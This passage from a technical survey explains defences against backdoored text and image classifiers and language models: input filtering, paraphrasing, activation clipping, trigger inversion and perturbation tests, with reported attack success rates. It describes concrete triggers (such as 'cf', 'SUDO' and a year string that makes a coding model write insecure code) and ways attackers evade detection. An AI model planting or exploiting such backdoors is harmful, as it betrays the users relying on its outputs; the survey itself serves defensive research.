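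The obvious remedy is to consider deleting several words together. Qi, Chen and colleagues tried this in the ONION study with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 shortened texts and combines the most natural ones for up to 20 rounds. Against sentence triggers on BERT, it lowered the ASR from 59% with ordinary ONION to 16% on tweets, and from 37% to 9% on news. But it helped little on film reviews, usually reduced accuracy more and took much longer, so the researchers preferred ordinary ONION.

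Sagar and colleagues tested a trigger made of several words that aren't rare, which activates the backdoor only when all of them are present. On Wikipedia comments, ONION lowered the ASR from 99.2% to 67.8%, but it also lowered benign accuracy from 82.4% to 68.9%. GPT-2 couldn't properly score the comments that weren't in English. Random edits worked better. Replacing 30% of the content words with synonyms left an ASR of 27.0% and an accuracy of 80.2%. Deleting a letter from 30% of the content words left an ASR of 34.1% and an accuracy of 80.4%, and took about seven seconds for all 5,000 texts.

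The trigger's length may explain this success. If the trigger has three words and the filter changes each with a probability of 0.3, all three survive in about 34% of texts (0.7³). A single-word trigger such as "cf" would survive in 70%, so random edits at this rate would be a poor defence against it.

### Rewriting the whole text

The main attack in *Hidden Killer* uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so there is no inserted word to find. The structure is a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Qi, Li and colleagues produced such sentences with SCPN, a network that paraphrases a sentence into a given structure. Researchers still test defences with this trigger, most recently in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor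 Removal* (2026).

No sentence-level filters existed in 2021, so the *Hidden Killer* study tried two of its own. Back-translation translates each text into Chinese and back into English with Google Translate, in the hope that the trigger will not survive the trip. The other filter uses SCPN to rewrite every text into a common structure, a subject followed by a verb phrase. These are the ASRs for BERT on film reviews:

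| Filter | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Accuracy of a model without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| ONION | 40.3% | 81.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Back-translation | 49.9% | 53.8% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Fixed structure | 58.3% | 66.4% | 62.0% | 82.0% |

ONION had almost no effect on the structure trigger, as expected. Back-translation did little better, probably because a good translation keeps the order of the clauses. It also left the rare word in place about half the time, perhaps because translation systems often copy unfamiliar strings, as they do names.

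Only the fixed structure substantially lowered the ASR of the trigger it was designed for, and the remaining 62% is still high. Some of that may be ordinary misclassification, since SCPN had rewritten these reviews twice. Both filters reduced accuracy by seven to ten points even on a model without a backdoor, so Qi, Li and colleagues considered them impractical. An attacker could also choose the fixed structure as the trigger, and the filter would then add the trigger to every text.

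These are results for a small model from 2018. Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, repeated the comparison on much larger models trained to classify the same reviews. For Qwen2-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, the ASRs were:

| Filter | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Accuracy of a model without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
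| None | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| ONION | 54.0% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| Back-translation | 56.7% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 92.1% |
| Fixed structure | 75.9% | 90.3% | 77.4% | 93.0% |

The accuracy losses were much smaller than for BERT, so clumsy rewrites apparently affect the large model less. Most of the triggers also still worked on it. Back-translation was more effective against the structure trigger than in 2021, lowering the ASR to 49.6% on Llama-3-8B. The translation software may explain part of this difference.

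### Paraphrasing with a language model

A large language model can paraphrase more freely than a translator. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each text, then gave the result to the suspect classifier. They expected ChatGPT to preserve the meaning and drop anything that adds nothing to it, such as a stray "cf".

They also trained a replacement that runs on the user's own computer. They collected 10,000 sentences from the internet, had ChatGPT paraphrase them, and trained GPT-2 to produce the same paraphrases. This technique, knowledge distillation, teaches a small model to imitate a large one. For the suspect model BERT, each cell gives benign accuracy, then ASR, in per cent:

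| Trigger and dataset | No filter | ONION | ChatGPT | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", AG News | 94.5 / 100 | 93.3 / 51.2 | 91.2 / 2.7 | 88.1 / 4.8 |
| "cf", SST-2 film reviews | 94.7 / 100 | 90.9 / 18.4 | 91.8 / 11.8 | 85.2 / 12.8 |
| "cf", MR film reviews | 83.4 / 100 | 81.4 / 48.2 | 85.9 / 17.1 | 80.9 / 24.8 |
| Biblical style, AG News | 91.3 / 89.7 | 88.4 / 84.5 | 87.4 / 37.1 | 80.6 / 65.7 |
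| Biblical style, SST-2 | 87.4 / 86.7 | 84.5 / 85.2 | 85.4 / 50.3 | 84.5 / 62.6 |
| Biblical style, hate speech | 93.1 / 90.1 | 91.4 / 89.7 | 86.1 / 36.3 | 84.2 / 57.7 |

ChatGPT almost always dropped the meaningless "cf". A biblical style is harder to remove because it affects the whole text, and a paraphrase may keep some of it. ChatGPT's worst result with BERT was on SST-2, where many reviews are fragments. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fragments leave little room to change the style. The trained GPT-2 was nearly as good as ChatGPT at removing "cf", but much worse at changing style.

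Newer models can be much harder to protect. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested paraphrasing on LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. The ASR fell only from 100% to 94.9%, while the share of ordinary questions that the model answered acceptably fell from 82.8% to 66.4%. A paraphrased film review has to preserve only whether the reviewer liked the film, but a paraphrased question has to preserve many details that the answer depends on.

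Dropping random tokens worked no better in the same study. Removing 10% or more of the tokens reduced the share of acceptable answers to below 60% for the backdoored model, and to below 70% even for a clean one.

ONION's results on current language models depend almost entirely on the attack. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), with ONION in place, the CBA attack had an ASR of 26% to 50% on AG News, depending on the model, while Sleeper and Paraesthesia still had ASRs of 98% to 100%. In 2021, too, ONION could halve the ASR of one trigger and have no effect on another.

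Agents store notes and retrieve them later, so a trigger can reach them through these notes as well as through the user's prompt. *MemPoison* (2026) therefore describes paraphrasing both the notes before the agent stores them and the user's queries before the agent searches its memory. It also tested a simpler filter that discards any text above a maximum perplexity. With a maximum of 75, the AgentPoison attack had an ASR of 0% and the agent's accuracy was 75%. Raising the maximum to 200 increased accuracy to 89%, but it also increased the ASR to 39%. The newer attack, also called MemPoison, was harder to filter out without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

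### What a rewrite can change

Benign accuracy on film reviews understates the harm a text filter can do, because a review can lose much of its content and still be recognisably negative. Some edits in the tests above were serious. SCPN paraphrased "interesting and fun" as "interesting and funny". Synonym replacement changed "where you want to be" to "where you neediness to be". ONION deleted "i", "am", "sam" and "clue" along with the trigger from a review that alludes to the film *I Am Sam*.

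ONION is especially likely to delete names because many are rare words. Changes to numbers can be worse, since the sentence may remain fluent. If a paraphraser turned "transfer 1,500 euros" into "transfer 15,000 euros", neither perplexity nor a classifier's accuracy would reveal the error.

Edits are even more likely to damage program code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) adapted ONION to code by replacing GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model trained on programs. This improves the scores, but deleting one variable name can still stop a program from running. That matters if an agent has to execute the program, but may not if the suspect model only has to classify it. A filter could leave names, numbers and code untouched, but an attacker could then put the trigger in one of them, for example in a file path.

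The rewriting model may itself have a backdoor. A model that follows instructions may also follow a command in the text instead of paraphrasing it. Jiang and colleagues point out that an online service receives every text, which may be unacceptable for medical or business data, and that it may refuse some inputs. Refusals are a particular problem for a hate-speech classifier, which has to process offensive text. A local model keeps the data in-house but may be less accurate, as the trained GPT-2 was.

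Jiang and colleagues also found that language models tend to make texts more formal when rewriting them. The 2023 survey on language-model backdoors describes an attack that exploits the same tendency in translation software. Its trigger is the formal wording that back-translation produces, so a user who filtered inputs by back-translation would activate the backdoor with ordinary inputs.

### Filtering past the embedding layer

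Most of these problems arise because the filter has to return words. After the embedding layer, a defender can instead adjust activations, the numbers the model computes internally. BadActs does this for text, much as FIRE does for images. BadActs isn't strictly an input filter, because the trigger has already entered the model.

Yi and colleagues start with a small set of clean texts. For each neuron i, they record the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its activation. For a new text x with activations rᵢ, BadActs calculates the share of the N neurons that behave normally:

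s(x) = (1/N) × (number of neurons with μᵢ − 3σᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ μᵢ + 3σᵢ).

The BERT model in their tests has 12 layers with 768 output neurons each, so N = 9,216. If the activations followed a normal distribution, about 0.3% of them, or 28, would fall outside their ranges on a typical clean text. A trigger pushes more of them outside. BadActs flags a text as suspicious if s(x) is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that a fifth of clean texts are flagged. This is acceptable because BadActs purifies flagged texts instead of rejecting them.

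To purify a text, BadActs moves every abnormal activation to the nearest end of an allowed interval. If a neuron's interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5 and its activation is 0.9, the new value is 0.5. An activation of 0.3 stays as it is. The intervals come from an optimisation that minimises

(average squared change in the model's outputs on clean texts) + λ × (total width of the intervals).

The first term keeps the intervals wide enough for ordinary texts, and the second makes them as narrow as possible. The factor λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the defender can find the minimum by gradient descent.

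Yi and colleagues tested four triggers on four datasets. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

| Trigger | ASR with ONION | ASR with BadActs | Poison accuracy with BadActs | Accuracy of a model without a backdoor on the same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 25.8% | 9.9% | 88.7% | 93.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 87.0% | 15.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Biblical style | 91.5% | 35.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
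| Sentence structure | 96.2% | 34.6% | 61.5% | 76.1% |

One result for sentence structure is evidently a misprint, so the average here uses the value that fits the study's other figures. Average benign accuracy was 93.1% with BadActs and 88.1% with ONION, compared with 94.3% for models without a backdoor or filter. BadActs is clearly better than ONION on every trigger, although about a third of the style and structure attacks still succeeded against it.

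The last column also shows that even a model with no backdoor misclassified nearly a quarter of the texts with the structure trigger, because the paraphrasing network had damaged their meaning. In a two-class task, those errors count towards the ASR, so no filter in other tests could bring it close to zero on such texts.

Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep the activations of triggered texts close to normal. On film reviews, this lowered poison accuracy from 81.1% to 75.0% for the rare-word trigger and from 57.2% to 43.6% for the sentence-structure trigger. They describe the drop as moderate, but with only two classes, a poison accuracy of 43.6% means that more than half of the attacks succeeded.

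BadActs requires a set of clean texts and the ability to read and change activations throughout the model. A user with that much access could also try pruning or retraining the model, so BadActs is an alternative to those repairs as well as to input filters.

Newer methods apply similar ideas to models that write text. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes two of them, CS-ADS and CleanGen. CS-ADS steers the output by contrasting activations, so it needs access to the model's activations. CleanGen uses a second, trusted reference model to replace suspicious tokens, which requires control over the output as the model writes it. Steering can also disturb the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the direction in activation space that suppresses a backdoor may overlap with the one that produces refusals.

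## Recovering the trigger in order to remove it

A defender who knows the trigger can remove it and leave the rest of the input alone, for example by painting over a yellow square in an image or deleting the trigger word "cf" from a text. This avoids most of the conflict between security and fidelity. Usually the defender doesn't know the trigger, but can try to infer it from the suspect model's behavior. Trigger inversion does this by searching for a pattern that makes the model give the same label to almost any input it is added to. The search is slow and usually requires the model's weights and some clean inputs, but the defender runs it only once, before using the model.

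### Searching for a patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced trigger inversion for images in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Their search describes a trigger with two arrays the size of the picture, a pattern δ and a mask m. In the notation of Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, the triggered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the pattern is 1 at that point and the mask is 0.2, the new brightness is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

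The defender picks a class z, starts with a random mask and pattern, and adjusts both by gradient descent to minimise

(average loss of F(x′) for class z) + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The first term is small when the model assigns nearly all the altered pictures to z. The second penalises large masks, and λ balances the two. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, which the defender repeats for every class because they don't know which one the attacker chose.

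Every class has some mask and pattern that will make the model predict it, even in a model without a backdoor, since covering most of a picture can change the prediction to almost anything. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the attacker's class should need a much smaller mask. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 12, 85, 90, 94, 98, 100, 103, 107, 110 and 116. The median is 99, and half of the sizes lie within 8.5 of it. The first class is 87 away, about ten times that distance, so its mask and pattern probably show a trigger.

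Once the defender has m and δ, they can remove a faint overlay with simple arithmetic. In the example above, (0.6 − 0.2 × 1)/0.8 = 0.5 restores the original pixel. Where the mask is 1, nothing of the original remains, so another model has to fill in the missing pixels. The subtraction also damages pictures without a trigger. A clean pixel of 0.5 would become (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375. The filter therefore has to detect whether the trigger is present, or learn to leave clean pictures unchanged.

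A fixed mask and pattern can describe a sticker or an overlay but not a warp, which moves pixels by amounts that depend on their position and so changes each picture differently. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how often the triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse revealed the attacker's class. In 50 trials per attack on CIFAR-10, the recovered triggers revealed it every time for a patch and a faint overlay, but in only 16% of trials for a warp and 18% for a trigger that differs from picture to picture, compared with 10% for guessing.

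### Training a purifier from the recovered trigger

Xu and colleagues' method, BTI-DBF, does not require the defender to specify the trigger's form. It works on features, the numbers that the network's convolutional layers compute from a picture and pass to the final layers. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of labelled clean pictures (5% of the training set in the tests).

The method first looks for the features that the model uses to classify clean images. It gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values until the model classifies clean images correctly from the selected features and wrongly from the rest. The remaining features should include those that respond to the trigger.

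It then trains a generator, a network that turns a clean picture into a triggered one. The generator learns to change the leftover features as much as possible and the selected features as little as possible, while changing the picture itself only slightly. Because the method doesn't search class by class, inversion took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of the time needed by the earlier method in *UNICORN* (2023).

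Finally, the defender trains a purifier to undo the generator's changes. For each clean picture x, the purifier receives both x and the generator's triggered version of it. In both cases, its output should look like x, have the same features as x and get the correct label. The defender then runs the inversion again with the purifier in place, to find triggers it still misses, and trains the purifier on those too. For a BadNets patch, repeating the inversion and training lowered the ASR from 16.3% to 1.2%.

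Chen and colleagues, who designed REFINE as an alternative to inversion, compared three inversion-based filters on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then Chen and colleagues' measurement of the ASR, in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2 / 100 | 76.4 / 37.4 | 86.1 / 23.0 | 89.1 / 5.6 |
| Blended | 91.0 / 100 | 87.3 / 89.5 | 84.1 / 53.5 | 87.4 / 61.5 |
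| WaNet (warp) | 91.2 / 100 | 83.8 / 6.2 | 85.6 / 6.7 | 88.6 / 4.4 |
| PhysicalBA | 93.8 / 100 | 89.0 / 52.4 | 90.0 / 41.0 | 91.7 / 9.5 |
| BATT (rotation) | 92.5 / 100 | 72.3 / 5.9 | 75.0 / 0.9 | 89.9 / 4.8 |
| Label-consistent | 92.1 / 96.0 | 83.6 / 38.7 | 75.1 / 1.9 | 89.5 / 88.9 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.3 / 97.2 | 85.5 / 31.5 | 68.8 / 9.6 | 88.9 / 46.0 |

BTI-DBF left an attack success rate of 5.60% for BadNets and 61.52% for Blended. In Chen and colleagues' example pictures, the pattern it recovered for BadNets matched the real patch, but its pattern for Blended looked very different from the real overlay, so the purifier had learned to remove the wrong pattern.

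The results for rotation favour inversion, because ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP had almost no effect on that trigger. The low ASRs for the warp are harder to explain. Neural Cleanse rarely identified the attacker's class for warps in Xu and colleagues' tests, yet the ASR here is only 6.2%. Perhaps the purifier alters each picture enough to break a delicate warp, whatever trigger it trained on. That effect disappeared on larger pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, where the warp's ASR was 91.8% with Neural Cleanse and 92.2% with BTI-DBF.

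Xu and colleagues' own ASRs for BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 are far lower: 1.2% for BadNets, 1.0% for Blended and 1.1% for the label-consistent attack, compared with 88.9% for the label-consistent attack in the table. Three researchers worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. The backdoored models may have differed, for instance in the strength of the overlay, but neither study establishes the cause.

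A weakness in the first step of BTI-DBF could make its results unstable. *BAN* (2024), a study of backdoor detection, points out that nothing limits the size of the feature mask, so the optimisation can select nearly every feature. If the mask is all ones, the generator has no features left to change, and the best result comes from returning the picture unaltered. *BAN* limits the mask and reports that this corrects the problem. A trigger spread over the whole picture may also share features with the objects in it, which Yang and colleagues suspect is why BTI-DBF failed to recover their chessboard trigger.

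### Triggers that nobody planted

The search can also return a pattern that works as a trigger but isn't the one the attacker planted. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 models trained normally on clean data and found 315 patterns that worked as triggers, with at least one in every model. One, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, made a model assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures to the same wrong class when pasted onto them. It covered 0.9% of each picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger in another model. If both were in the same model, an inversion method that searches for small masks would return the smaller patch instead of the planted trigger.

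Text models have natural triggers too. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed one sentiment classifier's answer from positive to negative for 90% of the reviews tested. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass.

Recovering a false trigger can be worse than recovering none. According to Chen and colleagues, a purifier trained on a false trigger may damage the features of ordinary pictures and leave the real trigger almost untouched. Removing a natural trigger is still useful, because an attacker with access to the model could find and use the same pattern without poisoning anything. However, a defender who finds one may stop searching for the real trigger.

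### From pixels to words

In text, the choice of a word has no gradient, so gradient descent can't search for a trigger word directly. Searching among embeddings instead usually gives a useless result. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) gives an example from TrojAI, a US government competition in finding backdoored models, in which the trigger was the word "immensity". Gradient descent produced an embedding that changed the model's answer for all 20 test sentences but didn't belong to any word. The nearest word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of the sentences. The model isn't trained on the points between real tokens, and many of them produce the attacker's label by accident.

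PICCOLO makes the whole path from word to label differentiable. It represents a word as a vector of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Matrix multiplications then replace both the tokeniser and the embedding lookup. A tokeniser may split "judgements" into "judgement" and "s", for example, and the multiplications produce the embeddings of both pieces.

To search for a trigger, the defender inserts an unknown word into a few clean sentences and represents it with a vector that gradient descent can change. The optimisation raises the probabilities of words that push the model's prediction towards a chosen label. A result made of whole words is easier to use than a mixture of word fragments.

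Because the final vector still isn't one-hot and a trigger may consist of several words, PICCOLO tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words instead of trying to recover the exact trigger. A backdoored model should be unusually sensitive to some of the trigger's words, even if none of them activates the backdoor alone.

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors. They measured the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. PICCOLO scored around 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods. These scores measure how well each method helps a defender decide whether to trust a model. A defender could also filter the suspicious words out of inputs, but Liu and colleagues didn't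 test how well that would work.

### Lowering the temperature

Shen and colleagues' method, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), tries to reach an actual token sequence. It also replaces each one-hot vector with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, but controls how concentrated the mixture is. Each token j has a score wⱼ, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

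weight of token j = exp(wⱼ/t) / Σ exp(wₖ/t),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and t is the temperature. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.25, the scores become 8, 4 and 0 before the exponentials, and the first token takes nearly everything:

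| Temperature | Weights for scores (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 2 | (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| 0.25 | (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) |

A search that started at a low temperature would get stuck, even though its result would always be close to a real token. Suppose the second score rises from 1.5 to 2.5. That token's weight rises from 0.35 to 0.59 at a temperature of 1, but from 0.12 to 0.88 at 0.25. Outside such narrow transitions, the weights hardly change with the scores, so the gradient gives little information about which other token would be better.

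DBS therefore begins with a high temperature and lowers it during the search. At regular intervals it checks the loss, which is small when the current mixture makes the model assign the chosen label to nearly all the clean sentences. If the loss is small enough, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same scores. Otherwise it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search takes a different route. It accepts a result only if each position has settled on one token and the loss is still small.

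This backtracking works because the defender can recognise a wrong answer. The attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the real trigger must have a very small loss. If the search settles on a token with a large loss, it has found something else and should go back. Most optimisation problems don't allow this check because nobody knows how low the loss could go.

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, using 20 clean texts for each scan. Most of the models came from TrojAI. The share that DBS classified correctly on the competition's test sets was:

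| Task of the suspect model | DBS | Best of the other methods | Time per model with DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 3.4 minutes |
| Finding names | 91.6% | 89.7% | 10 minutes |
| Answering questions | 90.5% | 78.3% | 9 minutes |

Shen and colleagues also used DBS to scan 120 models for three stealthier attacks. It correctly classified 95% of the models in the test with *Hidden Killer*'s sentence-structure trigger, 100% when the trigger was a pattern of synonym choices, and 87.5% when the trigger was a phrase that worked only if all its words were present. These figures are probably optimistic, because they seem to have chosen the thresholds after seeing how the same models scored.

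A search for fixed tokens can expose a trigger made of sentence structure, presumably because some words that often open such a structure, like "when you", are enough to activate the backdoor by themselves. Finding these words helps the defender reject the model, but filtering them out of inputs doesn't remove the trigger, because deleting "when you" from a triggered sentence leaves the clauses in the attacker's order.

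Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to retrain 60 backdoored models, which lowered the average attack success rate from 98% to 6% and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. They didn't test the triggers in an input filter. They also tested DBS against an attacker who trains the model to keep the trigger's loss from becoming very small. At the attack's strongest setting, DBS classified only 55% to 65% of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but the trigger worked only 43% to 53% of the time.

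Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, particularly as the models grew, although it took a lot of computation. But they consider traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. A search over token sequences cannot represent such a trigger. They recommend filtering inputs at runtime as one of several layers of protection, along with checks on where the data and the model came from.

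### Letting a language model propose the trigger

A search can also propose whole triggers and test them, which requires no gradients through the input. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to propose the triggers. Llama looks for odd patterns in training texts that carry the suspected target label and inserts them into texts with other labels. The suspect model's loss on the altered texts serves as feedback for the next proposal. Llama's weights stay fixed, and only its instructions change between rounds.

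In one example, Llama identified "cf" as a recurring string in reviews with the target label. Adding it to another review raised the probability of the attacker's label from 0.5% to 99.7%, as calculated from the model's raw scores. The feedback is essential for more complicated triggers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repeated refinement, the attack success rate for a sentence trigger in hate-speech data rose from 7.8% to 100%.

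Like Shen and colleagues, they used the triggers to retrain the model. Across four attacks and three datasets, the average ASR fell from 93.3% to 14.3% and accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. Accuracy fell much further in one case, from 90.6% to 70.3% for the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews. The method requires the poisoned training data, so it suits a developer who collected a suspicious dataset better than a customer who downloaded a finished model.

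Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the backdoored model to write out its trigger. Asking the model for the trigger without this training doesn't work, because it has learned that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour and language models are poor at reversing what they have learned. Extra training on reversed examples, with the answer before the prompt, hardly helped. Even with 200 attempts per question, the overlap between the best guess and the real trigger averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

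The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The model receives a request that it should refuse, without the trigger, and proposes a trigger that might make it comply. The software adds the proposal to ten such requests, and a second language model judges how many of the answers are harmful. If a is the share of harmful answers and b is a score for shortness, the reward is

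(a + a × b)/2.

A single-token trigger has b = 1, and an 11-token trigger has b = 0.75. If both work 80% of the time, they score 0.8 and 0.7. A short trigger that never works scores 0, because a, the success rate, appears in both terms.

In a model whose trigger was the word "SUDO", an early proposal, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. The model later proposed "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, which scored 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.98. For four of the five backdoors tested, the reward stayed near zero for a period and then jumped suddenly. For the fifth, which made a coding model write insecure programs, the reward rose gradually. That model kept proposing ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code, which is another example of triggers that nobody planted.

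The resulting list of triggers goes to an inspector, a separate language model placed in front of the backdoored one. It flags prompts that contain a listed trigger or something close to it in meaning. On test sets with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the inspector classified 89% to 100% of prompts correctly, depending on the backdoor. ONION, adapted to flag prompts instead of deleting words, classified about half correctly, which is no better than guessing.

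To use this method, the defender has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, because otherwise the judge can't score the proposals. The defender also needs the poisoned training examples for the reversed training, and reinforcement learning failed without that step. The experiments ran on eight data-centre graphics cards, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the training needs much more computation than traditional defences.

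Even a perfectly recovered trigger can be awkward to filter. The trigger "sudo" is also an everyday Linux command, and the coding model's trigger was the line "Current year: 2024". An inspector that flags anything similar would probably reject some ordinary requests from programmers, and a test with 100 clean prompts per backdoor could easily miss this.

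## Rejecting inputs by perturbing them and comparing outputs

A defender can sometimes detect a trigger without knowing what it looks like, by changing the rest of the input and checking whether the model's output changes. Most triggers have to work on any input, so they override everything else in it. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) put the trigger word "cf" into texts made of random words, and a backdoored model still classified 99.56% of them as positive reviews. The output for an ordinary input should change when its content does, so an output that stays the same however badly the defender damages the input is suspicious.

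### Blending pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to images. It overlays several copies of the incoming picture with different clean pictures and runs the suspect model on each blend to get class probabilities. If the input is an ordinary stop sign, the overlays should make the model's predictions uncertain. If the sign has a yellow square that triggers the label "speed limit", the square remains visible in every blend, and the model should keep predicting that label.

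STRIP measures the model's uncertainty about each blend by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and highest if all classes are equally likely. STRIP averages it over the blends and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. Here is an invented example with three blends, where the probabilities are for "speed limit", "stop" and "warning":

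| Blend | Sign with yellow square | Entropy | Sign without it | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.16 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.49 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.28 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1.37 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.09 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 1.16 |
| Average | | 0.18 | | 1.34 |

The entropy for the first blend of the clean sign is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49. Any threshold between 0.18 and 1.34 separates the two signs.

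Gao, Xu and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula only measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities across classes for each blend. If the model gives "speed limit" 98% for one blend, "stop" 98% for the next and "warning" 98% for the third, its prediction changes every time, yet the average entropy is 0.16, lower than for the triggered sign in the table. STRIP works because blending pictures usually spreads the probabilities more widely.

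### Two kinds of error

The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that a detector rejects, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. Raising STRIP's threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. The defender has no triggered inputs, so they choose an acceptable FRR and set the threshold from the scores of clean inputs. In one CIFAR-10 test, the scores of clean images averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and an FRR of 1% gave a threshold of 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images scored below 10⁻⁸.

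At a false rejection rate of 1%, the false acceptance rate was 0% for both CIFAR-10 triggers and for traffic signs. It was 1.85% for a small square on handwritten digits, although the text of *STRIP* reports a rate below 1% in every case. These tests used 100 blends per picture, but ten were enough for the traffic signs. Those ten added about 6 milliseconds to a normal running time of 4.6 milliseconds.

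The results are this good partly because the backdoors were strong, with attack success rates of 99.86% to 100%. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, also tested STRIP on another group's published backdoored model, whose trigger worked 97.4% of the time. STRIP accepted 7.3% of the triggered inputs (FAR) at a threshold that rejected 3% of clean ones (FRR).

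### Replacing words

The text version of STRIP replaces words because they can't be averaged the way images can. For each copy of the input, Gao, Kim and colleagues replaced a random 70% of the words with the most characteristic words of another text. On film reviews, the false acceptance rate was 10.3% at a false rejection rate of 3%. With only two classes, the replacement words often come from a review of the same class, so the model's prediction for a clean review can also stay the same across copies. Taking the words only from reviews of the opposite class lowered the false acceptance rate to 2.05%.

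The triggers in these tests were unusually likely to survive the word replacement. Each 100-word review contained seven trigger words, each with a 30% chance of surviving, so at least one survives in 92% of the copies (1 − 0.7⁷). A single "cf" survives in only 30% of the copies, and the model processes the others as clean text.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, found that STRIP hardly worked on text at all. On average, it rated a random triggered text as more suspicious than a random clean one 52.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, with an FRR of 11.9% and an FAR of 85.3%. Rejecting 11.9% of all texts at random would have given an FAR of 88.1%. (An appendix to *DUP* swaps the definitions of the two rates, but the way the study sets its thresholds fits the usual ones.)

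The near-chance average covers three datasets (film reviews, business reviews and news), four triggers (a rare word, an inserted sentence, biblical style and a sentence structure) and four models, from BERT to two language models with about three billion parameters, so one unlucky combination doesn't explain it. However, Hu and colleagues ran STRIP on short texts, averaging 19 to 31 words, with only five copies per text. They replaced half the words and didn't restrict the replacements to the opposite class. At that replacement rate, a one-word trigger survives in all five copies of only about 3% of texts. More copies would make the score less noisy but wouldn't keep the trigger in place, and replacing half the words probably ruins a style or a sentence structure as well. The result is good evidence against this low-compute version of STRIP on short texts, but weaker evidence against stability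 tests that leave the trigger intact.

### RAP: one specially trained word

RAP keeps the whole text and adds one word at the beginning. The defender first chooses a class to protect, such as "positive" or "not spam", which an attacker would probably target. The added word should lower the model's confidence in that class somewhat if the text is clean, but hardly change it if the text contains a trigger.

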